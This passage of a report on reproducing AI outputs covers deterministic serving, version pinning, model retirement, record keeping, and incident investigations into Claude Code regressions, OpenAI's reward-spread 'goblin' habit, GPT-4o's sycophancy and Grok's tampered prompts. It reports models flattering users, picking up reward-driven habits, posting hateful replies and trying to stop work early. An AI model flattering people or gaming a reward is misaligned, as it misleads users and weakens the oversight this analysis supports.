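They propose checking the output afterwards instead. The server generates tokens the fast way, then recalculates them in blocks of a fixed size before releasing them. If a token differs, the server discards it and everything after it, then continues from the last token that matched. More than half the requests needed no correction. Requests that don't need repeatable output can skip the check. *CoRun* (2026) suggests padding the work to a repeatable size, so that most ordinary fast methods add numbers in the same order each time. Either approach would suit an office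 that needs repeatable output for decisions about applicants but not for drafting newsletters.

### What serving software offers in 2026

SGLang and vLLM, another widely used open-source program for running models, both have a mode for repeatable output. *Batch Invariance*, from vLLM, still describes vLLM's mode as beta. An operator can turn it on with one setting on supported NVIDIA, AMD or Intel processors. The developers have verified it on open-weight models including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama.

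Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested these modes more strictly in *Vosti*. They call a system deterministic if the same prompt and the same starting state for the random draw, run on the same model, software and hardware, always produce exactly the same scores at every position of the output. They compared scores bit by bit while varying how the server did the work. In one test, they changed the size and order of the batch. In another, they had the model write an answer token by token, then had a separate copy of the system read the prompt followed by longer and longer parts of that answer.

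| Software and mode | Model | Matches with different batches | Matches between writing and reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary | Llama 3.1 8B | 177 of 296 | 53 of 384 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 |
| SGLang, deterministic (Triton) | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 3 of 384 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant (FlashAttention 3) | Gemma 3 4B | 193 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
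| SGLang, deterministic (FlashAttention 3) | Gemma 3 4B | 206 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| Vosti | Both | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 |

The names in brackets refer to alternative methods for one part of the calculation. With FlashAttention 3, SGLang also matched every time on Llama. vLLM's results for Gemma were poor, but Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of verified models. An operator should therefore check the list, or run a test of this kind, before relying on the mode's name.

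The test comparing writing with reading matters especially to auditors. Their quickest way to check whether a stored answer came from a given model is to give the model the whole text at once and look at the scores. If the software handles reading and writing differently, even genuine records will show small mismatches, and the auditor has to decide how large a mismatch to accept.

A mismatch in the scores usually doesn't change the chosen token, so users would notice a difference less often than these numbers suggest. The last row describes Vosti, the researchers' own system. They proved that its scores don't depend on how it schedules requests, groups them into batches or reuses stored values, though the proof relies on some components they had to trust. Vosti generates text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

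Customers of a hosted model can't switch on any of this themselves. OpenAI's changelog for July to November 2026 announces no such mode.

### Repeatable doesn't mean stable or correct

A model can repeat the same mistake every time, as Claude did with Simpson's spacecraft cases. Repeatable output can also make a decision look firmer than it is. Suppose the model's scores for "accept" and "reject" are almost equal for some applicant. In deterministic mode, the office will get "reject" every time and may conclude that the case was clear, even though an extra space in the application might have changed the answer.

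This matters when an investigator asks whether the applicant's surname affected the decision. She could replace the surname, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. Unless the software is deterministic, a change might only be noise. Even if it is deterministic and she knows that the new text caused the change, any other harmless edit might have done the same. She would have to try many surnames and many harmless edits, and compare how often each kind changes the decision.

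For most oversight, then, repeating behaviour within a tolerance is the more useful aim. This requires enough runs, but not identical arithmetic. If a case gives the same decision 50 times in a row, the true rate of different decisions could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. It takes about 300 identical results to lower this limit to 1%.

### Aliases and pinned versions

A program can call a hosted model by an alias such as "gpt-4o", which the provider may point to a newer version at any time, or by the name of a dated version such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". Using the dated name is called pinning. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest", which follows the model in ChatGPT, changed at least four times between June and November 2026. OpenAI offers this alias for trying out improvements and recommends other models for products.

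Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025), in *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, measured how often developers fail to pin the model version. A code smell is a programming habit that makes software harder to maintain but doesn't cause a fault by itself. They wrote a tool that looks for five such habits and ran it on 200 open-source Python systems that use language models. It found calls without a pinned model version in 72 of the systems (36%) and calls that didn't set the temperature in 73.

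Mahmoudi and colleagues checked a sample of the tool's warnings by hand and found that 22 of 23 about versions and 19 of 23 about temperature were right. They didn't estimate how many cases the tool missed, so the true shares could be higher. Half of the systems came from an earlier study and half from a search of GitHub, a website that hosts code, so the results may not apply to the private software of banks or public offices. The advice to set the temperature is also dated, since developers can't follow it with GPT-6 Astra.

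A pinned version may keep its faults as well as its strengths, and an office would not want to stay for long on a version that misreads images. It is usually better to pin a version, test each new one on past cases and then switch deliberately, as Mahmoudi and colleagues recommend. The office then has a date and a reason for every change of model, while a team that uses an alias may discover a change only when applicants complain.

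Even when a user pins the model name on a hosted service, the provider still controls the serving software, the batch size and any text it adds to the prompt.

### When a provider retires a model

Pinned versions also expire. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer quotes a notice that OpenAI will shut down several dated versions of GPT-5 on 10 December 2026. One is dated 7 August 2025, so it will have been available for about 16 months. The customer had followed good practice by pinning a version, but was unsure whether the notice covered only that version or the alias too. OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" once it has announced the model's retirement, and customers can keep using it until the shutdown date.

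Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to a retired model fail. It currently lists some active models as not retiring before September 2027. These periods are long enough to move a product to a new model but short compared with the life of a mortgage or the time in which a rejected applicant might take a bank to court.

An office can use the notice period to run the old model on a large set of past and invented cases and store the answers as a reference for testing the replacement. But once the old model is gone, the office can't run it on new cases. If an applicant claims two years later that the model treated people from her district unfairly, the office can study the stored decisions, but it can't test what the model would have decided if she had lived elsewhere.

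Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models takes away researchers' access to ones they need for comparisons. It has promised to preserve the weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again some day. One retired model, Claude Opus 3, is still available to paying users of the Claude app and, on request, through the API, but Anthropic makes no commitment to do the same for every model. Preserving weights is much better than deleting them, since a retired model could in principle be run again for an important investigation, but this doesn't help outsiders until the company grants them access.

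With open weights, the deployer can keep a copy indefinitely and use a digest to show that the file is unchanged. Thinking Machines warn that a different graphics processor or a new version of the software can still give slightly different numbers. To repeat an exact output in ten years, the office might have to keep an old machine running as well as the files. If it only needs similar behaviour, newer hardware will probably do, provided someone tests it. For decisions that people may challenge years later, being able to keep the model is a strong argument for open weights, though these models have, on average, followed instructions less reliably.

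### What a record must contain

To replay a result from a model, somebody needs to have stored:

- the complete prompt in its original order, including the system prompt, the tool definitions and any documents
- the exact version of the model, or a digest of the weights if they are open
- the settings, such as the temperature, the seed, the reasoning effort and the maximum length
- the versions of the harness and the serving software, and the type and number of processors
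- every tool call, with its time and the result it returned
- the original output, and any changes that a person made to it

Details such as the number of processors can affect whether an output can be reproduced. LMSYS reports that its deterministic mode worked with a model on one or two processors but needed changes for larger groups. A log of approved changes to the harness, like the one Akhtyamov's design produces, would help show which version was in use on a given day.

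Users of a hosted model can't complete this list. They don't know what hardware the provider used, and parts of the prompt, such as the encrypted summaries in Codex, may be hidden from them. They can still store everything they sent and received, which is enough to show what happened but not to repeat it exactly.

An investigator who replays an agent's session with the stored tool results can find out whether the model would take the same steps again. If she runs the tools live instead, she tests how the system behaves today. A live replay can also do damage, because an agent that sent 200 letters in the original session may send them again.

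Finished programs that don't call a model need a much shorter record. To rerun the office's income check, someone needs the code, the applicant's data, and the versions of the programming language and any other software the code uses. Barnes notes that results may still differ in the last digits because of parallel processing or processor settings, so he recommends publishing digests of the output files with the code.

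He also describes how a finished project can become inconsistent without anyone noticing. For example, a script may produce data that a later step uses in a figure. If an agent changes the script and nobody reruns that later step, the figure no longer matches the code. The simplest protection is to rerun everything from the beginning before publishing.

### Should people publish the prompts or only the code?

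Researchers disagree about how much of an agent's work they should preserve. Barnes, an astronomer, wants scientists who use a coding agent to publish the full transcript of their conversation with it, the instruction files and the name of the model that answered each prompt. He also wants them to add a "supervision log" of all changes to the files, including those made by hand. He prefers open-weight models because outsiders can examine them.

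His proposal is part of a ladder with six levels of trust. At the third level, other people can rerun the code and get the published results. The fourth adds the transcripts. At the fifth, the researcher rebuilds the analysis with a different agent and gets results within ranges stated in advance in the original publication. At the sixth, independent researchers confirm that they have done the same.

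In *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI*, Barba (2026) argues that documenting every prompt is both unmanageable and mistaken. Much of a long session is dead ends, and scientists have never recorded the dead ends in their own thinking. She would keep the finished code, tests that capture its trusted behaviour, a history of changes and a file of decisions. An entry in that file might record that the team chose a compact storage format because memory ran out on large grids, and list the alternatives the team rejected. The tests don't depend on who wrote the code, so they still work after the provider has retired the model.

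Her view is convincing for anyone who wants to use or check the result. If a program calculates a planet's temperature, a colleague needs to know whether the calculation is right, and 3,000 prompts are a poor way to find out. Sending the same prompts again would not recreate the program either, since the model may answer differently. Barnes himself says that researchers should work from the publication rather than simply feed the old prompts to another agent.

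Finished code may not show how people arrived at it. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to try 40 ways of analysing a drug trial and publishes the one that makes the drug look effective. The code may be tidy, pass all its tests and give the published result every time. The decision file may contain a sensible reason, written afterwards, for choosing that method. Only the transcript would show the other 39 attempts. This is the best argument for keeping transcripts. Barnes's claim that they can help to determine an agent's motivations is weaker, because an agent's explanation of its own choice may be wrong.

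Barba warns that because agents now draft the tests and the decision file, a careless researcher can accept them without understanding them. She calls this the most serious risk and doesn't claim that any document prevents it. Her preferred tests also record what the code does now, so if the code contains an unnoticed error, the tests will count the wrong result as correct.

The burden of keeping transcripts is a weaker objection than it used to be, because software can save them automatically and text takes up little space. But the saving has to be automatic. Barnes used thousands of prompts to build vaibify, a tool meant to help researchers reach higher levels of his ladder, and most of the early prompts are lost. So far, vaibify can confirm only the first three levels.

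Publishing transcripts is riskier than keeping them, because the bank's prompts may contain customers' names and account details, and a company's may contain trade secrets. A reasonable compromise is to publish the code, the tests and the decisions, and to store the transcript where an authorised investigator can read it. For public research without confidential data, there is little reason to withhold the transcript.

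## When behaviour goes wrong, how is the cause traced?

Stored prompts, versions and settings are most useful when a system starts giving worse answers and nobody knows why. The fault may be in the prompt, the weights or the code, or in several at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each explained their own failures of this kind in some detail. Almost everything known about the causes comes from these companies' accounts, and outsiders have been able to check only parts of them.

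### Three faults in Claude Code that looked like one

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three unrelated changes, none of which altered the model's weights (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. Users saw a message about the change and could switch back, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April.

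The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make it cheaper to resume an old session. Servers cache the processed part of a conversation so that they don't have to process it again for each request. After an hour's break the cache is gone, and the next message can be very expensive. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, gave the extreme example of a session with 900,000 tokens, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic therefore had the harness delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour.

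Because of a bug, the harness deleted Claude's earlier reasoning again at every later turn and kept only the latest block. Claude went on working without the record of why it had made its earlier edits. The shortened prompts also no longer matched the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

The third change was an instruction in the system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so on 16 April Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic later ran ablations, removing one line of the prompt at a time to measure its effect. One test showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

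The dates help explain why users experienced a single decline. Only the lower effort setting was in force until 26 March, when the caching bug began to overlap with it. When Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, anyone who worked in resumed sessions still had a forgetful agent and could reasonably have concluded that the effort setting wasn't to blame. None of the three faults was active from 10 April until the new instruction took effect on 16 April. Each change also affected different people. Someone who had switched back to high effort and always started new sessions would have noticed nothing until 16 April. In early March, Anthropic found it hard to tell the complaints from the usual variation in user feedback. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by its response.

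### Why Anthropic's tests missed them

Anthropic's tests showed that lower effort led to slightly worse results and much shorter waits, but Anthropic misjudged whether users cared more about quality or speed. Better tests alone would not have prevented this mistake.

The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and the staff's own daily use. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle for an hour, so a test that always begins with a new session can't catch it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause after it started looking. It calls idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he spends more time in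 old sessions than in recent ones.

The length limit's effect was hard to detect because it was small. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without seeing any loss. Suppose a model normally solves 80% of the tasks in a test and a new instruction lowers this to 77%. Detecting the difference takes about 2,900 tasks per version by the usual statistical standards. Running the same tasks on both versions reduces the number somewhat, but a test with a few hundred tasks could easily miss the drop.

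Anthropic later ran its automatic code reviewer on the faulty caching change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could read the other relevant code repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew which changes to submit, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised on ordinary changes. Anthropic has since promised a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt, slower rollouts of risky changes, and more staff using the same version as customers.

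### What an outsider could learn from session logs

Stella Laurenzo, AMD's senior director of AI, complained on GitHub that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. InfoQ credits her with an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) posted a report written by Claude that contains the same figures.

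In this team's sessions from 30 January to 12 February, Claude read 6.6 files for every file it edited. From 8 to 23 March, it read 2.0. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7% between the two periods.

But Anthropic's explanation can't account for most of the change, because the ratio had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. The logs end on 1 April, so they cover only the first week of the caching bug and none of the period with the length limit.

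benvanik blames a different change, which removed the text of Claude's reasoning from the logs in stages between 5 and 12 March. Cherny replied on the forum Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny, that this affected only what users see and not how much the model reasons. The timing supports him, because the decline began while the logs still contained all the reasoning. By late February, the typical block of reasoning had shrunk by about two thirds.

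Cherny also named "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason, as a possible cause. Claude Code began to use it when Opus 4.6 came out in February. This fits the dates much better, but Anthropic's later report doesn't mention adaptive thinking, so the start of the decline remains unexplained.

Other explanations are possible. The user ran at most three sessions at a time in February, but five to ten or more in early March, spread over ten projects. Judging by the percentages, the early baseline also rests on only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the later period. And the ratio had already dropped from 21.8 to 6.3 between the last week of January and the first week of February, before any of the changes anyone has blamed, so it seems to depend heavily on the task. A script that caught Claude trying to stop work early fired 173 times after 8 March and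 never before, but the user wrote it in response to this behaviour.

The logs can therefore show that Claude behaved differently for one team and roughly when this began, but not why. Adaptive thinking can be switched off with a setting, so the team could have learned more by repeating some of its old tasks on the same code with and without it.

Most users can no longer read Claude's reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening his own logs and finding only an encrypted signature, to which Anthropic holds the key.

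Outsiders also have trouble confirming a repair. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user still found brevity instructions in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had withdrawn the limit. The phrases the user quotes, such as "short and concise", do not appear in the withdrawn instruction, so they may come from another part of the prompt.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

The faults in Claude Code were in the prompt and the harness, but a stranger problem at OpenAI began in training. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI describes how its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The increase did not look alarming at the time, but the habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

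OpenAI found that the goblin mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality that adds a playful system prompt. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality.

The Nerdy prompt doesn't ask for goblins, so OpenAI looked at how it had trained the personality. During reinforcement learning, one of the scores rewarded answers in the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems and found that in 76.2% of the datasets, this score tended to be higher when an answer mentioned a goblin or gremlin.

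OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit had spread, researchers tracked mentions of goblins during training with and without that prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. Some of the model's answers then became examples for later fine-tuning, and the examples for GPT-5.5 also contained many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

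This is good but not conclusive evidence that the habit spread from the Nerdy training. OpenAI doesn't report training the same model again without the reward, which would be the most direct test but probably very expensive.

### What the prompt patch leaves in place

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. When employees tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, they immediately noticed the goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt to suppress them.

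The instruction was a reasonable repair for a harmless habit, but it didn't change the weights, so it doesn't help anyone who uses GPT-5.5 with a different prompt. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who like the goblins.

The patch also makes the fault harder to see. A tester who examines Codex with its normal prompt might conclude that GPT-5.5 has no such habit. If somebody later shortens the prompt by deleting a seemingly pointless line about goblins, the habit will return, and that edit will look like the cause. A ban on goblins would also do nothing about any less obvious habits the same reward may have encouraged, such as making weak arguments sound clever.

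A team that uses such a patch should therefore record which fault it suppresses and test every new model without the patch. Once a model passes, the team can delete the patch.

A year earlier, OpenAI had a better option because it could restore the previous version of a model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. With GPT-5.5, no earlier version had the same abilities without the habit.

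Restoring the old model showed that the update had caused the problem, but not which part of the update. OpenAI's first explanation, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Three days later, it wrote that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the sycophancy. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy, but it called its account an early assessment.

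Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. But the formal tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version, which flattered them. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI later acknowledged that releasing the model was the wrong decision.

### Grok's hidden instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok answers posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. This stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of the replies, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

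VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's statement that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI normally reviewed such changes, but it said this review had been "circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI promised further checks and began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

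In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI again traced the behaviour to instructions, this time added by code. According to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July gave Grok a set of outdated instructions. xAI removed lines one at a time and identified three that caused the behaviour. They were instructions not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human. Grok therefore produced more hate in threads full of hateful posts. xAI switched the bot off after 16 hours, deleted the added text and rewrote the surrounding system.

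A reviewer who read only the official prompt would have missed those lines. xAI had promised checks in May, and in July US lawmakers asked which of them it had introduced (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

### What the published prompts made checkable

Publication of the system prompts let outsiders test their effects. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the New York Times ran 41 political questions through Grok's API with system prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third, according to the New York Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The version without xAI's editorial instructions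 gave much more neutral answers. This is strong evidence that the prompts affected the political slant of Grok's answers, provided the API used the same model throughout.

Outsiders could also rule out an explicit instruction in the system prompt as the cause when, soon after its release, Grok 4 began drawing attention for searching for Elon Musk's views before answering controversial questions. The prompt contained no such instruction (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*), so people looked for the cause in the model. xAI said that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and looked up what its company or Musk thought. The company responded by editing the prompt, and Willison (2025) could link to the exact edit. As with the goblins, the prompt masked a tendency of the model.

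The July incident is much harder to check. Part of xAI's account can be confirmed. One of the outdated instructions, not to blindly defer to "mainstream authority or media", was in the prompt xAI published in May, as Newsday reported at the time. But xAI also changed the public prompt over the weekend of 4 July, telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to Czopek (2025) in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. xAI's full statement, reposted in *Groks instructies*, doesn't mention this edit.

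xAI removed that line too after the antisemitic posts, so the fact that the posts stopped doesn't show which text was responsible. It restored a similar permission on 15 July, which suggests that it didn't consider the line the main problem. The ablations might settle the question, but xAI published only their conclusions. To repeat them, outsiders would need the complete prompt that the bot received, the conversations and the same model.

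### Where the causes were and where the repairs were made

| Incident | Cause | Repair | Time from change to repair | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, lower effort | Harness setting | Same setting | 34 days | The setting, which they could change |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | Harness code | Same code | 15 days | Symptoms in their own sessions |
| Claude Code, length limit | System prompt | System prompt | 4 days | The wording, but not the test results |
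| Goblins | Reward in training | Prompt for GPT-5.5, training for later models | About 4 months to the first repair | GPT-5.5 in Codex with and without the patch |
| GPT-4o | Several changes in training | Prompt, then the old weights | About 5 days | The model's behaviour |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | System prompt | A few hours | Replies that people had saved |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that added instructions | Code and the added text | 16 hours until xAI switched the bot off | Part of the outdated wording |

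How long a fault lasted seems to have depended more on how obvious it was than on whether it was in the prompt, the code or the weights. Anyone could see that Grok was praising Hitler, whereas a slightly less thorough coding agent looks much like an agent with a harder task. The location of a fault doesn't predict how long it lasts. Both the fastest and some of the slowest repairs were to ordinary text or code, and OpenAI replaced GPT-4o's weights faster than Anthropic fixed its caching bug.

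Companies often respond to a fault in the weights by changing the prompt, because it is quick. This is sensible in an emergency, as when OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt on a Sunday night because the model was flattering people. It is less sensible as a permanent solution, particularly for dangerous behaviour, because models don't always follow their prompts.

### Changing one thing at a time

The companies' investigations suggest a general procedure. Let B(P, W, C) be the share of test cases that a system handles properly with prompt P, weights W and code C. Suppose it worked with the old versions P₀, W₀ and C₀ and fails with the new ones, P₁, W₁ and C₁. An investigator can then proceed as follows:

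1. Collect cases that fail, including the circumstances, such as an hour's break in the session, and decide how to score them.
2. Run the complete old and new systems on these cases several times, to make sure that there is a real difference.
3. Start with the new system and restore only the old prompt, then only the old weights, then only the old code. Each time, keep the other two unchanged.
4. Start with the old system and introduce each new version alone.
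5. Repeat the process on smaller parts of whatever turns out to be responsible, such as lines of a prompt, changes to the code or rewards in training.

Suppose the old system handles 95% of cases correctly and the new one 80%. If restoring the old code raises the score to 94%, while restoring the old prompt or weights changes nothing, the fault is in the code.

The failure can involve more than one change. If restoring either the prompt or the code brings back 95%, the failure occurs only when the new prompt and the new code are used together. If neither helps alone but restoring both does, each new version is enough to cause the failure by itself. Because of these cases, the fourth step is necessary, and sometimes so is a test of all eight combinations of old and new versions. Anthropic's length limit caused damage in combination with other prompt changes, so an investigator who tested it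 with an older prompt might have found no problem.

Investigators should save the prompt exactly as the model receives it, because code often acts by changing the prompt. Code added lines to Grok's prompt and removed earlier reasoning from Claude Code's. Anyone could have seen both faults, without understanding the code, by comparing the complete prompts from before and after each update. If sending the saved prompt straight to the model reproduces the failure, the code caused it by changing the prompt.

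The procedure can take a lot of computation. Tracing a drop from 80% to 77% would take about 14,500 runs in total across the old system, the new one and the three partial restorations. Finding the responsible part of a training run may also require retraining the model without it. OpenAI could quickly establish that GPT-4o's new weights were at fault, but gave only a tentative account of which changes in training had caused the problem.

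### Why users of a hosted model usually can't do this

A user of a hosted model controls only part of what the procedure requires. The provider can change the system prompt, the serving software or the model during the test, and may be running experiments that give two customers different versions on the same day. A user who changes only one thing may therefore be comparing systems that differ in several ways. The user also can't restore a model that the provider has withdrawn.

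Users can still run some partial tests. Anthropic's changes affected Claude Code but not the API, so a user who sent the same task and context to Opus 4.6 through the API, using their own fixed harness, could have found evidence that the model was not the problem. They could not have learned from this which of the faults was responsible. Claude Code also has a public changelog with dated versions, so a user may be able to install an older version and compare. This would reveal a fault in the program on the user's computer, but not one on Anthropic's servers.

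A deployer who uses an open-weight model and has kept the old prompts, weights and code can run the whole procedure without asking anyone. The weights of GPT-4o and of Grok on X were not available to outsiders during these incidents, so outsiders had to rely on the companies for the decisive experiments.

The companies have reasons to be accurate, since customers and former employees may contradict them, but they benefit from explanations that make a failure look accidental and resolved, and they choose which results to publish. In all these cases, users or employees had noticed something odd before the company explained it. A fault that slightly changed which applicants an office rejected might never prompt a complaint or an investigation.

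## Who answers for AI-generated software?

Tracing a fault to a line of code or a reward in training doesn't settle who has to answer for it. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026) gives an example. A developer asks a model to add a feature to a university's enrolment program, and the model's code contains a division by zero. The developer skims the diff and approves it. The program later fails, and a student can't enrol.

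The model wrote the faulty expression, but somebody else should have caught it, somebody decided to release the program, and somebody owes the student a working service. These may all be different parties. Camargo argues that to hold any of them responsible, we need to know what they contributed, what duty they had, and what evidence connects the two. For example, the people who wrote the model's training data contributed something, but they had no duty to check this program.

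### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". As Farrag and Saber summarise it, the gap arises when an operator can't fully predict what a machine will do. Blaming the operator then seems unfair, but the machine can't bear responsibility either. The developer in Camargo's example couldn't have known that the model would divide by zero, and nobody can sue or dismiss a model.

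One can object that she didn't need to predict this particular error to be blamed for it. She knew that models make mistakes, and she chose to use one and approve its code. If a man lets a bad-tempered dog loose in a playground, we blame him even if he couldn't have known which child it would bite.

This objection closes most of the gap for generated code, because a program stays the same until somebody changes it, even if the model that wrote it is unpredictable. The division by zero fails every time the program reaches it, so a test could have found it before release. The objection is weaker when an agent changes a live system and nobody approves the individual steps. It also doesn't close all four kinds of gap that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished in 2021: a society can lack someone to blame, someone who can explain the failure to those affected, someone who answers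 to the public, or someone who works to prevent the next failure. A developer who chose to release the code may deserve the blame and still be unable to explain what went wrong.

M. C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the opposite problem, in which we find someone to blame too easily. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the person nearest to a system's failure absorbs the blame, despite having had little control over it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, management asked for twice as many pull requests, and each reviewer's load doubled. If a reviewer there approves a faulty change, her name is on the approval, even though she didn't decide how many changes she had to read that day.

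One can object here, too, that she could have refused. Camargo points out that a review can affect whether code is released even though it doesn't change the code, so she had some control. But the managers, who had more control than she did, also made a decision about release when they asked for more code than people could carefully review. If we take the objection seriously, it therefore moves much of the responsibility away from the last person who touched the code.

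Jarmak recommends holding people responsible only for what they control. In a database incident she discusses, the same failure could affect both the main data and the data needed for recovery, and a warning in the prompt did not limit the possible damage. The prompt's writer would bear much of the responsibility if they had also set the permissions, but if somebody else had set them, blaming the writer would make that person a crumple zone, someone blamed for a failure they had little control over.

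### What the providers' terms say

Companies that sell coding tools say the user is responsible for the code the tools generate. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents for nine coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. The policies usually give users both the rights to the output and the responsibility for checking it. Under OpenAI's terms, users own the output and must evaluate whether it is accurate and suitable. Anthropic's consumer terms provide the service at the user's own risk and cap the company's liability at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater.

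Under some terms, including Replit's and Cursor's, a customer may also have to cover the provider's losses if a third party sues over how the customer used the product. OpenAI gives its business customers some protection of this kind, but not if they switched off or ignored the relevant safety features.

Treude calls these findings preliminary, and he reports no clause from the ninth tool, Amazon's CodeWhisperer, for which he had only a 2023 service level agreement. But the pattern seems general. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) found that every set of generative AI terms it examined made users rather than the provider liable for the output. None explained how users could understand or control the way their inputs led to that output.

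Treude mainly criticizes the terms for treating everything an agent does as the user's own use of the product, however much the agent did by itself. This is reasonable when a developer accepts a single suggested line, but harder to defend when an agent has spent a night changing forty files. A provider can reply that the user chose to delegate the work. But the provider also chose to release the agent, usually knows more about its weaknesses, and is the only party that can retrain it. Even if the contract settles which of them pays, the other may still be at fault.

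### Following a change through nine events

For their comparison of four coding agents' documentation with seven providers' terms, Farrag and Saber collected 121 documents, 107 of them distinct, including pages on the controls that GitHub applies to the agents' work. They divided the life of a code change into nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the code, opening a pull request, running automatic checks, review, approval, merging and deployment. At each event they recorded five things:

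- who may act
- who acted, and under whose name
- who has to check the work, and whether anything forces them to
- who bears the consequences under the terms
- what record remains

A second person, who hadn't seen the original answers, classified the checking mechanisms again. Agreement between the two coders, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.81 on whether a mechanism holds up the work until the check is done, and 0.75 on whether a person performs the check. That is good agreement, but the figures are based on only 13 and 12 decisions, so the true values could be as low as 0.44 and 0.28. The coders disagreed about only one mechanism, because the second coder couldn't find the quoted rule in the archive, where the page had never downloaded properly. Fewer than half of the entries in the full map had a second reader.

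None of the nine events appears in the terms in the sense programmers use. Where "assignment" appears, it means transferring the contract or a licence, and "deployment" means installing software. The terms make users responsible for "output" in general, so a team can't tell from them whether it has to check a change at review, before merging or before deployment.

The documentation is more specific, but the four tools differ a good deal:

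| Tool | Documented rule for merging an agent's change | Whose name is on the agent's commits | Duty to check output in the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | The agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request | The agent's, with the person as co-author | Explicit for individuals, none found for volume customers |
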